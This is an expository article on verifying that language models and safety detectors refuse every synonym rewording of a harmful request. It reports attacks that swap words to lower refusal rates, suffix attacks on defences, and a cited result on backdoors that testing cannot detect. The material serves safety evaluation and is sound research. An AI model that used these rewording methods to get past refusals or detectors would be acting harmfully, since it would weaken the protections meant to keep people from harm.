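# Verifying that a language model refuses a harmful request under every synonym substitution

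## What would it mean to certify that a model refuses every rewording of a request?

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to decline requests for help with harmful acts. To certify a refusal is to prove that a model declines every wording of such a request in a stated set, including wordings that nobody has tried. Here, the set contains every prompt a person can make by replacing words in the request with synonyms. Most tools for such proofs come from the formal verification of neural networks, which researchers developed mainly for image classifiers and have only recently applied to text.

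Word choice affects refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmful prompts that eight freely downloadable models tended to refuse. In each prompt, they found the word that pushed the model most strongly towards refusal and tried to replace it with a synonym that had no association with harm. This was possible in 64% of the prompts, and in those the swap cut the refusal rate by 8 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. The study changed only one word per prompt, whereas a certificate has to hold when every word may change at once.

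### From a prompt to an answer

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Common English words mostly get one token each, while rarer or longer words break into several. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives the example of "Hello, world!", which becomes three tokens with the numbers 7592, 2088 and 999. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers called the token's embedding. The rest of the computation involves only real numbers, and a synonym swap amounts to changing one or more of these vectors.

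Many layers of arithmetic then transform the vectors. In the last step, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) sets out as "unembedding", a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". Software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $t_1 \dots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ is therefore a product:

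$$P(t_1 \dots t_n \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

When a model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and harmful instructions on the next. An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but many deployed systems sample.

### What counts as a refusal

The simplest way to define a refusal is with a list of phrases. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it contains one of a few fixed strings, such as "i'm sorry", "i cannot" and "advise against". A computer can check this quickly, but the rule makes obvious mistakes. For example, an answer that began "I cannot recommend this lock pick highly enough" would count as a refusal.

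Zhang and colleagues use a second language model to look for an explicit refusal in each answer, meaning a sentence that declares the assistant unable, unwilling or not permitted to help with the request. They collect ten answers to each prompt, so they can measure refusal as a rate rather than a yes or no. Their label still counts an answer as a refusal when the requested content follows that sentence, so a model can get a perfect refusal score and still give a harmful answer. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) likewise reports that a two-way label misses failures in which the model partly complies.

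A proof needs a definition of refusal that a machine can apply without discretion. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, call such a definition an oracle, a deterministic function that takes a complete answer and returns yes or no. A list of refusal phrases qualifies, and so does a judge model if it always gives the same verdict on the same text. Harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so any guarantee is relative to the oracle. If the oracle counts an apology followed by a burglary manual as a refusal, a model that gives such answers can still be certified.

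One way to avoid judging answers is to check the label from a safety detector instead. Many systems place this kind of classifier in front of the language model to label each prompt harmful or harmless before any answer exists. If a harmful label always triggers a fixed refusal message, labelling a prompt harmful is the same as refusing it.

### A running example

Take the request "Explain how to secretly enter a locked house". Five of its words have substitutes:

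| Word | Synonym set |
|---|---|
| explain | explain, describe, outline |
| secretly | secretly, covertly, quietly, stealthily |
| enter | enter, access, infiltrate |
| locked | locked, secured |
| house | house, home, residence, dwelling |

Each synonym set includes the original word, and the words "how", "to" and "a" have sets that contain only themselves. This follows the definition that Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, one of the papers that brought certification to text. For a prompt $x$ with words $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and synonym sets $S(x,i)$, the perturbation set is

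$$B(x) = \{\, x' : x'_i \in S(x,i) \text{ for every position } i \,\}.$$

Changing all five words gives "Outline how to stealthily infiltrate a secured dwelling", which is in $B(x)$. No sequence of swaps from the table produces "How do burglars get into houses?", so a certificate for $B(x)$ does not establish whether the model refuses that question, even though the request is much the same.

Some definitions also cap the number of words that may change. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, write the cap as $R$ and concentrate on the hardest case, $R = L$, where every word may change. The example here also lets every word change, and a cap of one word would reduce it from 288 prompts to 12.

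The property to prove is then

$$\text{for every } x' \in B(x): \quad P(\text{the model refuses } x') \ge \tau,$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is a number such as 0.99. For a detector, or for a model that always takes the most probable token, the outcome is fixed and the property becomes "refuses $x'$", without a probability. What makes it demanding is the "every". A deterministic model that refuses 287 of the 288 prompts has a refusal rate of 99.7% over the set, and the property is false.

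### Where synonym sets come from

The sets in the table are hand-picked. For experiments on thousands of texts, researchers generate them automatically, usually from word vectors. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors, which brings "hard" close to "difficult" but also tends to bring "good" close to "bad". Jia and colleagues therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart, and take up to eight of each word's nearest neighbours within a distance limit.

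A language model then filters the candidates by scoring a window of about six words on either side of the position, once with the original word and once with the substitute. Jia and colleagues drop the substitute if it lowers the window's natural log-probability by more than 5, which makes the text more than about 150 times less likely. Ye and colleagues instead treat two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their adjusted vectors is at least 0.8.

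A proof that covers every rewording needs a fixed set of rewordings. Jia and colleagues define one by computing the permitted substitutes for each word once, from the original sentence, and allowing one substitution per position. In an earlier attack that they built on, the attacker changed one word at a time and recomputed the permitted substitutes from the altered text. A word could therefore change repeatedly and drift from its original meaning, and one substitution could allow or rule out others.

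Giving all the words in a synonym set the same embedding would make certification trivial, because the model could not tell them apart, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that linking each word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, put 19,122 of their 50,000 words into a single class. That class contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", which a classifier of film reviews needs to distinguish. The filtered sets are imperfect too. In one altered review in the paper, "unless" replaces "till", giving "I could n't wait unless this comes out on DVD". A proof about such sets can be correct even if the words in them don't all mean the same thing.

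### Testing, attack and certification

Testing means running the model on some prompts from $B(x)$ and recording the results. An attack searches for a failure, using earlier results to guide later attempts. Jia and colleagues use an attack that keeps a population of 60 altered texts and changes and recombines them over 40 rounds, looking for one that the model gets wrong. Both methods can refute the property with a single example, but neither can establish it without checking every prompt in $B(x)$.

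A verifier certifies that a model has a property. It is a program that takes the model, the perturbation set and the property, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete, so either quality is trivial to achieve alone. An attack, which searches for a counterexample, can be used as a kind of verifier by treating a failed search as "true". Szász and colleagues point out that such a verifier is complete, because a true property has no counterexample to find, but not sound.

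A safety guarantee must be sound, but most practical verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute bounds that are certain to contain everything the model could output on the perturbation set. If even the worst value within those bounds counts as a refusal, the property holds. If the bounds are too wide, the verifier ends in what *FAME* (2026) describes as a "don't know" state, where the model is not certified but may still be safe.

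A certificate can fall short of proof in two ways. First, some verifiers estimate probabilities from random samples. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) note in *NLP verification*, a review of the work on text, that these verifiers can wrongly return "true" with a small probability, typically 0.01%, and so are not strictly sound. Second, verifiers treat the model's arithmetic as exact, but deployed models round. In one common number format, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes out as 0 if the machine adds first and rounds down, and as 1 if it subtracts first. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences to behave well in exact arithmetic and badly on particular machines, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Because the networks were deliberately sabotaged, the result doesn't show how often ordinary rounding would break a certificate. But it does show that a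 certificate covers only the mathematical model, and that extending it to the running system is an assumption.

### Bounding robust accuracy from both sides

Researchers usually report results over a test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model responds correctly to every member of the perturbation set. For harmful requests, the correct response is to refuse. Robust accuracy normally can't be computed exactly, because that would require a complete check of every set, but an attack gives an upper bound and a verifier gives a lower bound.

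Suppose there are $n$ requests, of which $r$ are truly robust. An attack runs on all of them and fails to break $a$. Any failure that it does find is a real member of a perturbation set, so the request in question was not robust. All $r$ robust requests must therefore be among the $a$ survivors. A sound verifier certifies $c$ requests, and each of those is robust by the definition of soundness. Hence

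$$\frac{c}{n} \le \frac{r}{n} \le \frac{a}{n}.$$

The left-hand figure is certified accuracy. Better attacks bring the right-hand figure down, and tighter proofs bring the left-hand figure up.

Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 film reviews that a small neural network labeled positive or negative. They trained the network three ways: normally, with randomly reworded reviews added to the training data, and with an objective that favors certifiability.

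| Training | Right under attack (upper bound) | Certified accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Reworded reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Trained for certification | 75.0% | 74.2% |

In the last row, the two methods give bounds less than one point apart, and the true value lies between them. In the middle row, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, and we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the attack was too weak or the proof too loose.

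Ye and colleagues show how far ordinary accuracy can be from either bound. BERT, a widely used text model, labelled 91% of film reviews correctly, but a synonym attack cut this to 20.1%. A modified BERT, which labels each review by a vote over many randomly altered copies, reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, no attack using synonyms from their sets can push the modified model's accuracy below that figure. The guarantee applies only to the modified model.

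For large language models, the upper bound on robustness that an attack provides needs careful interpretation. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked several defences by appending text to harmful prompts, a different kind of change from a synonym swap. Most of the deterministic defences scored nearly 0%, so their true robustness to this kind of change must also be near zero. Defences that randomly alter the prompt still scored above 60%, but Chen and colleagues expect their true robustness to be quite low, since 20 added tokens are enough to change what a request means. They conclude that the randomness hampered the search for successful attacks. A high score under attack can mean either a strong model or a poor attack, so they turn to certificates.

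### Labels and generated answers

Most certified results so far are about classifiers. Casadio and colleagues found that the datasets in this literature usually pose classification tasks, and that hardly any earlier work had used safety-critical data. Chen and colleagues certify safety detectors because these are also classifiers, which take a prompt and output a label.

A generated answer is harder to certify because the model runs once per token, each chosen token feeds into the next run, and the choices may be random. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that verifiers built for deterministic networks cannot handle this combination. Their program bounds the probability that the answer to a prompt satisfies an oracle, but it works on one prompt at a time, whereas a certificate for the locked-house request has to cover all the prompts in $B(x)$ and the possible answers to each. Chen and colleagues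 mention the shortcut of certifying only that the answer does not begin with "sure", the opening that many attacks try to force. An answer that meets this condition could still begin with "First, check the back windows", so certifying a label or first word does not show that the answer is harmless without a separate argument.

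## How many prompts must be checked, and can a clever algorithm avoid checking them?

A computer can run all 288 versions of the locked-house request through a model in minutes. For texts a few times longer this becomes impossible, because the number of versions multiplies with each replaceable word. The choice at one position places no limit on the choice at any other, so every option for the first word combines with every option for the second, and so on:

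$$|B(x)| = \prod_{i=1}^{L} |S(x,i)|.$$

A word without substitutes contributes a factor of 1, and the five replaceable words in the example give 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 288 versions. One more word with two options would double the number. A text with 100 replaceable words and five options for each has $5^{100}$ versions, or about $8 \times 10^{69}$.

Jia and colleagues found that the film reviews in their experiments had a median of $10^{31}$ possible rewordings each and a maximum of $10^{271}$. Checking every rewording of the median review at a billion per second would take about $3 \times 10^{14}$ years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. Most harmful requests are shorter than a film review, but a user can put one inside a story or a role-play of any length.

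The set of prompts can be described compactly, however. The table of synonyms for the locked-house request lists only 16 words. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) compares such compact descriptions to word lattices, which speech recognition and translation programs use to store huge numbers of alternative sentences. A lattice has a row of points joined by parallel arrows, one arrow per option, and each path from left to right is a sentence. The number of arrows is the sum of the numbers of options at each position, while the number of paths is their product. An efficient verifier would have to use the arrows to reach a verdict on all the paths without following each one. Whether this is possible depends on what information about the model is available to the verifier.

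### If the verifier can only submit prompts

Suppose the verifier can send prompts to the model and see whether it refuses, but knows nothing else about it. A customer who pays for access to a company's model is roughly in this position. Such a verifier provably must check every prompt to be certain that the model refuses them all.

Let $N = |B(x)|$, and suppose a sound verifier certifies a model after trying at most $N-1$ prompts, all of which the model refused. At least one prompt $x^*$ in $B(x)$ remains untried. A second model could answer $x^*$ and refuse every other prompt. The verifier would receive the same responses from this model, so it would try the same prompts and wrongly certify it, which contradicts soundness. Choosing each prompt based on earlier responses doesn't help, because every earlier response was a refusal.

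Random choices help only in proportion to the number of prompts tried. If a verifier tries at most $q$ of the $N$ prompts, there is at least one prompt that it tries with probability $q/N$ or less. When the model fails on that prompt alone, a verifier that certifies after seeing only refusals is wrong with probability at least $1 - q/N$. For half of the 288 prompts that is 50%, and for a billion out of $10^{31}$ it is practically 100%. (A random sample can still support claims about what share of the prompts fail, which is a weaker kind of guarantee.)

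Trained networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly, but somebody could build in a rare failure on purpose. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes a result by the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. They showed how to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets an attacker control a model's output, so that under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient test can tell the network from an honestly trained one. Their result concerns a particular construction and not models in general, but it makes it hard to dismiss a model that fails on exactly one rewording in $10^{31}$ as a purely theoretical worry.

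The argument no longer applies if the verifier has another source of information. Access to the weights gives the verifier the whole calculation that turns a prompt into a verdict, and some calculations are structured so that the worst prompt is easy to find.

### When each word contributes separately

The simplest such form is a sum. Suppose a safety detector gives each word a number, adds the numbers up, and labels the prompt harmful if the total is high enough:

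$$s(x') = b + \sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i(x'_i), \qquad \text{harmful if } s(x') \ge 0.$$

Here $a_i(w)$ is the contribution of word $w$ at position $i$ and $b$ is a constant. For the locked-house request, take $b = -1.0$ and these invented contributions, with 0 for the fixed words:

| Position | Contribution of each option |
|---|---|
| explain | explain 0.2, describe 0.3, outline 0.1 |
| secretly | secretly 0.9, covertly 1.0, quietly 0.3, stealthily 0.8 |
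| enter | enter 0.2, access 0.1, infiltrate 0.7 |
| locked | locked 0.6, secured 0.4 |
| house | house 0.3, home 0.4, residence 0.2, dwelling 0.3 |

The original request scores 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2. To find the lowest score in $B(x)$, take the smallest number in each row. No contribution depends on the other words, so the smallest total is the total of the smallest contributions:

$$\min_{x' \in B(x)} s(x') = b + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \min_{w \in S(x,i)} a_i(w) = -1.0 + 1.1 = 0.1.$$

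The worst prompt is "Outline how to quietly access a secured residence", and the detector still labels it harmful, so all 288 prompts are certified after 16 look-ups. With $b = -1.2$, the same prompt would score −0.1 and be a counterexample, so this method is sound and complete. The 100-word text with five options per word would need 500 look-ups.

Capping the number of swaps makes the check no harder. The best swaps at the five positions lower the score by 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so an attacker allowed two swaps would choose the two largest reductions, 0.6 and 0.2, which lower the score to 0.4.

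This shortcut relies on short word lists as well as on the sum. Each $a_i$ could be a neural network, and with four options one runs it four times. If the input could be any number in an interval, even a network with one input and one output would be hard to verify. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves this by a reduction from networks with many yes-or-no inputs.

Modern text models don't simply add up separate contributions from each word. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a version of BERT that classifies film reviews. Substituting "get" at one position raised the probability of the label "negative" by 12%. When "cinema" had already been substituted at another position, the same swap raised it by 18%. At probabilities this small (about 0.00002 to 0.00003), the two percentages would be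 equal if the words contributed separately to the score behind the probability. The effect of one swap can therefore depend on another, although these changes are far too small to alter the label.

One could still approximate the model by a sum. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks that do this. Such an attack measures how fast the classifier's output changes when each embedding changes slightly, assumes that the rate stays the same for larger changes, and picks the best swap at each position. But the embeddings of synonyms can lie far apart, and the rate can change abruptly between them. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier rated a news article 100% real. The swaps chosen using the approximation left it at 99.5% real, while a slower search that checked the classifier's actual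 output found a rewording that the classifier rated 79% fake. A verifier that relied on the approximation could have certified this article by mistake.

Lei and colleagues also examine submodularity, a weaker structure than a sum, in which each swap gains the attacker less the more swaps are already in place. A greedy attack, which repeatedly makes the most useful swap, then achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score. A failed greedy attack can therefore certify that no permitted combination of swaps would succeed. If a prompt must score at least 0.5 to get past a detector, and the greedy attack reaches only 0.3, then no permitted combination can exceed 0.3/0.63, or about 0.48.

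But the models known to have this property are very simple. Lei and colleagues prove it, under simplifying assumptions, for a stripped-down convolutional network and for a recurrent network whose memory is a single number. BERT lacks the property, because in Liu and colleagues' example, replacing "get" produced a larger gain after "cinema" had been replaced than before.

### Why no shortcut works for every network

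Only some models have this kind of structure. Complexity theory studies algorithms that must work for every model in some class, and how their running time grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether the model answers any prompt in $B(x)$ is in NP if the detector is deterministic, because a prompt that the model answers is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

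Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard, even for some classifiers with a very simple formula. They start from the subset-sum problem, where the task is to decide whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. Take the numbers 3, 6, 10 and 14 and the target 17. Build a text of four words whose embeddings are these numbers, and give each word one substitute with embedding 0. The model adds up the embeddings and computes the squared distance to the target,

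$$\left(\sum_i v_i - 17\right)^2,$$

and it answers the request only if the result is below ½. Keeping the first and last words and swapping the other two gives 3 + 14 = 17 and a distance of zero, so the model fails on that rewording. With a target of 18 no combination works, and the model refuses all 16 prompts. A fast and exact verifier for this model would therefore solve any subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. (The formula printed in their appendix asks for the largest distance, but the argument needs the smallest, and the surrounding text describes it that way.)

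The proof needs only two options per position and no cap on the number of changes. The formula is also convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and such functions are usually easy to minimize when the inputs can vary continuously. If a word could take any value between 0 and its own number, it would be easy to reach a total of 18 by taking all of the 14 and two-thirds of the 6. The problem is hard because words must be chosen whole. Allowing fractions makes it easy but changes the answer, because a prompt can't contain two-thirds of a word.

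However, subset sum is hard only when the numbers are long. If each of 100 words is worth a whole number up to 1,000, there are $2^{100}$ prompts but at most 100,001 different totals, and a program can find all the reachable totals by considering one word at a time. Lei and colleagues' proof therefore leaves open whether a model with low-precision numbers is easy to verify.

Wurm's construction closes that gap, since it uses only small constants such as ½, 1 and 2. It encodes a different NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, where the task is to meet a list of conditions that each offer three ways out. For a text with two options per word, a condition might be "word 1 is new, or word 2 is old, or word 5 is new". Let an embedding of 0 stand for the old word and 1 for the new one. The network uses the standard operation $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. If $s$ of the three statements in a condition are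 true, then

$$\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s-1)$$

is 0 when $s = 0$ and 1 when $s$ is 1, 2 or 3. Adding this up over all $m$ conditions gives the number that the rewording meets. If the model answers only when the total reaches $m$, then certifying it means proving that no choice of words meets every condition.

The network that does this is small, with two hidden layers and $4n + 2m + 1$ nodes beyond the inputs for $n$ words and $m$ conditions, or 1,201 nodes for 100 words and 400 conditions. Wurm also proves that an input with values other than 0 and 1 never scores higher than the 0-and-1 input it rounds to. Allowing values between those of actual words therefore doesn't make this problem easier, although it does in the subset-sum example. Exact verification over a continuous region of embeddings is also hard in general.

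A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can do the same calculation as Wurm's network, which has a different design. The early layers can use each word's position to write its 0 or 1 into a separate coordinate of a vector. An attention layer, which combines information from different positions, can then average these vectors into one that holds every choice, and later layers can count the conditions. The vectors need at least one coordinate per replaceable word, and vectors in large models have thousands of coordinates.

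Nobody trains a model to solve logic puzzles, and a slight change to the weights might destroy the construction. Work by Soltanalian, which Wurm cites, addresses the second problem. It shows that even with a small amount of random noise added to every weight in a network, a sound and complete verifier still can't run in polynomial time on average, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. Hardness therefore doesn't require perfectly tuned weights. But the noisy network is still contrived rather than learned from data, so the theorem leaves open how hard trained models are to verify.

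### Finding, minimizing, proving and counting

People who study word substitutions ask several questions about the same set of prompts. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sorts these questions into four tasks and gives the complexity of each when the network and the number of substitutions are unrestricted.

| Task | For the locked-house request | Complexity |
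|---|---|---|
| Finding | Find a rewording that the model answers | in NP |
| Minimizing | Find one with as few swaps as possible | NP-hard |
| Proving | Prove that there is none | in coNP |
| Counting | Count how many of the 288 the model answers | #P-hard |

The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof. Certifying that the model refuses every prompt is in coNP, because a single failing prompt proves that the answer is "no". The class #P contains counting problems, and a fast way to count failing prompts would also show whether any exist. The entries "in NP" and "in coNP" are only upper limits on difficulty, because these classes also contain easy problems. Constructions such as Wurm's are needed to show that finding a failing prompt and proving that none exists are hard.

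A reported failure is also easier to check than a report that there are none. If a program reports a failing prompt, anyone can run the model on that prompt to confirm it. Yang and colleagues point out that when a program reports no failures, it is difficult to know whether that is true or the program has a bug. A complete list of the prompts and the model's verdicts would resolve the doubt, but it would be as long as the perturbation set.

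That list is manageable if only a few words may change. Yang and colleagues prove that for any fixed cap $r$ on the number of changes, certification takes polynomial time. Their proof is a count. An attacker chooses $r$ of the $n$ positions and then one of at most $v$ options at each, where $v$ is the size of the largest synonym set. This covers every text with $r$ or fewer changes, because an attacker can also choose the original word, so there are at most

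$$\binom{n}{r} v^r \le (nv)^r$$

prompts. A verifier can run the model on each of them, and each run takes polynomial time.

The exact number is smaller. In the locked-house request, the five words have 2, 3, 2, 1 and 3 alternatives. One prompt has no changes and 11 have exactly one. Multiplying the alternatives for each pair of positions and adding the ten products gives 47 prompts with exactly two changes, so a cap of two leaves 1 + 11 + 47 = 59 prompts. The table compares this with a 100-word text in which each word has four alternatives, and assumes a system that checks 1,000 prompts per second.

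| Most words changed | Locked-house request | 100 words, four alternatives each | Time for the 100-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 401 | under a second |
| 2 | 59 | 79,601 | 80 seconds |
| 3 | 156 | about 10 million | 3 hours |
| 4 | 252 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 5 | 288 | about $7.8 \times 10^{10}$ | 2.5 years |
| all | 288 | about $8 \times 10^{69}$ | about $10^{59}$ years |

Almost all the prompts in the row for five changes, $7.7 \times 10^{10}$ of them, have exactly five. Each extra change multiplies the work by about a hundred at this length, so a "polynomial" running time here can be anything from a second to several years. For the smallest caps, though, checking every prompt is a good method of certification. Huang and colleagues give a similar example with typos that replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. The short sentence "you 've seen them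 a million times ." has 2,951 variants with up to three such typos.

An algorithm that works for every network probably can't avoid having $r$ in the exponent. Suppose we have a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a text with one word per person. The model adds 1 for every pair of acquaintances whose words have both changed, which takes a single ReLU per pair, and answers the request if the total reaches $r(r-1)/2$. With at most $r$ changes, it answers only when the changed words stand for $r$ people who all know one another. Verifying that the model refuses therefore means checking that no such group, called a clique, exists, and theorists widely expect that the exponent for this problem has to grow with $r$. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) also uses a clique problem to show that verifying two-layer networks with continuous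 inputs is hard even when the number of inputs is small.

A cap of two or three changes might be enough if failures usually needed only a few swaps, but the evidence on that is mixed. Jia and colleagues' attack fooled a normally trained classifier on one review by replacing "found" with "discovered", but changed 15 words in another. Against the network they trained for certification, the attack almost always succeeded after a couple of changes or not at all. A small cap would therefore catch most of the failures that this attack could find in that network. In an ordinary model, a certificate for two changes may miss many failures, because Yang and colleagues' attack on BERT needed 4.5 swaps on average for film reviews.

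### Transformers and texts of any length

Some theorems about transformers sound even more discouraging. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an encoder, a transformer that reads a whole text and returns one verdict, accepts any text at all. Many safety detectors work this way. If "accept" means "label harmless" and the texts are all harmful, a verifier has to show that the encoder accepts none of them.

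With no limit on the length of the text, this problem is undecidable for a broad class of encoders, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. The proof uses the problem of whether square tiles can cover a staircase-shaped region of some size, given a fixed first and last tile and rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. A text can list the tiles row by row, and Sälzer and colleagues build a four-layer encoder that accepts exactly the texts that describe a correct tiling. No algorithm can decide in general whether such a tiling exists, because a search that has failed so far might still succeed on a larger region. The original problem remains undecidable even when the encoder's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the text.

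If the length of the text is limited, an algorithm can try every text up to that limit, so the problem becomes decidable. Its difficulty depends on how the limit is written. If the problem's description must be as long as the longest text, the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, 20 digits can allow texts of a million symbols. The problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

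Sälzer and colleagues proved hardness for encoders with "hardmax" attention, which looks only at the best-matching positions. They left open whether the problem is also hard with softmax, the smoother version that real models use. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) largely answers that question for texts of unlimited length. It proves that the problem is undecidable even for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about word order. The proof treats the number of times each word occurs as the value of a variable and builds a transformer that accepts a text only if these values satisfy a polynomial equation. Deciding whether such equations have whole-number solutions is Hilbert's tenth problem, which has been known to be undecidable since 1970.

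Real computers work with a fixed number of digits, which makes the problem decidable again, but not easy. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other, so in the worst case it needs memory exponential in the size of the transformer. One reason is that even the shortest text a transformer accepts can be very long. The paper constructs a transformer whose size grows polynomially with $n$ but which accepts no text shorter than $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is more than $10^{19}$ for $n = 6$.

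These results for unlimited length don't apply to synonym sets. $B(x)$ is finite and its prompts all have the same number of words, so a verifier can always decide the question for a deterministic detector by checking every prompt. The NP-complete case does apply, because a verifier that was fast for all synonym sets could solve the length-limited problem by using the whole vocabulary as the synonym set at every position and trying each length in turn. Real synonym sets are much smaller than a vocabulary, but Wurm's construction shows that two options per word are enough to make the problem hard.

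Checking is harder still for a chatbot that writes an answer, because it can use its own output as working memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation that a computer can. If the output could be of any length, no algorithm could decide in general whether such a model eventually gives a harmful answer to even a single prompt. But operators limit the length of answers, so the number of possible answers is finite, though enormous.

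### Where a verifier can give way

If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every network and every synonym set. A verifier can still have any two of these properties. Checking every prompt is sound and complete but slow, while an attack is fast but unsound. A verifier can also have all three for a restricted class of networks, as it can for the additive detector.

Some verifiers are sound and complete but slow in the worst case. Wurm notes that such programs compete in an annual contest, using techniques such as splitting a problem into cases and ruling out many at once. They can do well because a problem that is hard in the worst case may have many easy instances, where a solver can prove early on that a whole group of combinations is harmless without examining each one. Bergsträßer and colleagues credit these tools with substantial progress on simple feed-forward networks,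 but describe transformers as "largely out of reach".

The other option is to give up completeness, which lets the verifier answer "unknown" on hard instances. Sälzer and colleagues state that their undecidability theorem does not rule out incomplete methods, and that all existing programs for verifying transformers are incomplete. For synonym sets, the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) recommends replacing each word's list of options with an interval that contains all their numerical representations. Building the intervals takes one pass through the synonym sets, which contain 16 words in the locked-house example, and doesn't require listing the 288 prompts.

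Certifying 1,000 film reviews with intervals took Jia and colleagues 5 seconds on the network they had trained for the purpose, while their attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. The intervals certified almost nothing on the normally trained network, so the speed is only useful if training has also made the network easy to verify.

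## What do tests on a sample of rewordings show?

Developers usually run a model on a few hundred or a few thousand test prompts and report how often it refuses. They rarely try to prove that it refuses every rewording of a request. Researchers have used such tests to measure how strongly refusals depend on wording. If the rewordings are a random sample, a test also gives a mathematical guarantee, though a weaker one than a certificate.

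### Measured effects of rewording

Zhang and colleagues cut refusal rates by 8 to 23 percentage points with single-word swaps. To choose which word to replace, they deleted each word or pair of neighbouring words in turn and measured how far the deletion moved the model's internal activations along a direction they had linked to refusal. A second language model then proposed up to ten substitutes, and the researchers chose the one that had pushed the first model least towards refusal in an earlier scan of more than 70,000 words.

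They made these choices using only Qwen3.5-4B, then gave the same altered prompts to all eight models. Five of the eight belong to the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 0.8 billion to 27 billion weights. The table shows how far explicit refusals fell in these five, and how often a separate judge model classified the answers as harmful.

| Model | Fall in refusal rate | Harmful answers before the swap | Change in harmful answers |
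|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 15.7 points | 24.1% | −1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 19.5 points | 3.8% | +2.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.4 points | 0.2% | +1.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.1 points | 0.1% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.6 points | 0.0% | +0.4 points |

Refusals fell far more than harmful answers rose, and the rise was clearly above zero only for the 2B and 4B models. Part of the gap may come from answers that change the subject, which count as neither refusals nor harmful answers.

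The swaps also changed the meaning of some requests. Two judge models that had no part in writing the substitutes accepted only 58% and 71% of the altered harmful prompts as equivalent to the originals. Among the prompts that the stricter judge accepted, the swap lowered the refusal rate by 1 to 11 percentage points across the eight models. The effect of wording alone is therefore smaller than the headline figures suggest, at least when only one word changes.

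On harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, the team also tried replacing the influential word with a random substitute. This lowered the refusal rate by 4 to 24 points. Choosing the best substitute lowered it by only 2 to 8 more, so most of the effect came from removing the original word.

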